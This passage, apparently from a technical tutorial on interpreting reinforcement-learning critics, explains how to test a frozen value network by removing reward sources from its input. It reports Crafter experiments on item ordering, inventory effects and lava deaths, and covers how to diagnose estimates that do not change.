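The most direct test is to visibly remove one reward source from the environment, then compute the critic's estimate for the altered state without further training. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* explains that information can affect an outcome, such as the expected return, only through the agent's behaviour, but affects a prediction of that outcome directly. This test concerns the prediction, so the agent doesn't need to act, and each state takes two evaluations of the network instead of thousands of rollouts. The evaluations must use the original critic, because a distilled student may respond differently from its teacher.

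Suppose the critic's input at the fork includes a notice listing what the chest room can contain. Removing the trap from both the notice and the room should raise the chest room's estimate from 8.00 to 8.67 if the critic overestimates the chest's probability, and to 9.00 if it overestimates the chest's reward. The estimate should stay at 8.00 if the critic ignores the trap. These predictions assume that the critic handles a missing item by leaving out its share of the estimate, which a neural network may not do.

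The investigator should write these predictions down before looking at the result. Otherwise, almost any rise between 0 and 1 could seem to confirm one of the explanations. A control also helps, such as changing the colour of a wall. If that changes the estimate as much as removing the trap does, the critic may be reacting to an unusual picture rather than the missing penalty.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) reports tests of this kind on thousands of states. The tests used a PPO agent trained on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each episode, the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gets +0.1 or −0.1 when it gains or loses health. The researchers froze the critic, changed one or two items in its input and checked whether its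 estimates came out in the order the game's rules imply.

An agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before the agent first collected one and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value. They ran similar tests for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and for a plant that the agent can eat only when it is ripe:

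| Test | States | Expected order found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe or unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

Unlike the CoinRun critic, this one clearly responds to the objects that bring reward. Naderi and colleagues also repeated the tests on earlier versions of the critic. The expected order became more common as the agent learned to collect each item, which suggests the response comes from experience with the reward.

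The diamond result is slightly weaker evidence for the rule about pickaxes. A critic that added one fixed bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also rank the version with both highest. A stricter test would be whether the pickaxe raises the estimate more when a diamond is present. Naderi and colleagues made this kind of comparison for water. Removing all visible water should matter most when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health, and it did in 82.25 percent of 9,473 states.

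Fixed bonuses for tools are also unlikely here because tools tend to lower this critic's estimates. Each achievement gives its reward only once, and the critic has no memory, so a full inventory is its best sign that most of the rewards are gone. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories between an early and a late scene from the same episode, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes in 89 percent of 10,000 cases. They formed this hypothesis from a few states in one episode, then tested it across the whole set.

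The inventory effect complicates any test that removes a tool. Taking away a pickaxe should lower the value because some rewards become unreachable, but it also raises the estimate because the game looks less advanced. In states with stone, which is everywhere in the game, the second effect is usually larger, so removing a wooden pickaxe raises the estimate even though the agent needs one to collect stone. An investigator who looked only at the direction of the change might conclude that the critic had not learned that stone requires a pickaxe.

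Naderi and colleagues replaced the diamond or iron with stone, which they point out is not neutral because the agent can mine it. Trying several replacements would show how much of the change depends on the choice of replacement.

These tests establish the order of the rewards' contributions but not their sizes, which are needed to calculate shares of the value. For the plant, the average drop in the estimate was 0.652. Eating it for the first time gives a reward of 1, but an unripe plant may still ripen, so the true drop may well be smaller than 1. Rollouts from both versions of each state would give the true drop, which could be compared with the estimated drop to check whether the critic weights the plant correctly.

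The same comparison would help with a stranger finding. The agent ended 69 percent of its episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, and in 72 percent of those cases the estimate was negative just beforehand. Naderi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent recognised its health was about to decline. That may be right, but without rollouts from those states, the negative estimates could also be the critic's errors.

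### When the estimate does not move

If the investigator removes the chest and the estimate for A stays at 8.0, the chest may still have contributed to that estimate.

The critic may have attached the value to something other than the chests. A table of values is the extreme case, because it stores one number for A and can't respond to a change in another room. Even if that number came entirely from chests during training, it would stay the same until the agent played again. With a step size of 0.1, the first run without chest rewards would lower the chest room's estimate from 8.0 to 7.1 on average, and the loss would reach A only on the third run. Replaying the training log without the chest rewards would reveal their share, because this tests where the number came from rather than what it now responds to. Neural networks can do something similar, as the CoinRun critic did when it attached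 value to the end of the level.

Another possibility is that the critic's input doesn't show the change. If the chest is behind a closed door, the input at A is the same whether or not the chest is there, so the output must be too. The investigator can check this by comparing the two inputs number by number. In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues found a landing prediction that was flat because the critic's input didn't show the change.

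The altered state may also be unlike anything in training. If every training level had a chest, the critic never learned what an empty room is worth, and its estimate there depends on how the network extrapolates. A large drop would be as hard to interpret as no drop. If ordinary play includes states in which the chest is already gone, it is better to use those. Otherwise, the investigator can train several critics with different seeds on the same data. If they agree much less about the altered states than about ordinary ones, the original critic's response to the change is probably arbitrary.

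A little more training can help distinguish an invisible change from the other two causes. The investigator freezes the policy and trains a copy of the critic on runs in which half the rooms have no chest. If the input shows the difference, the copy's estimates for the two kinds of room should move apart, towards 7 and −1. If it doesn't, both will settle near the average of 3.
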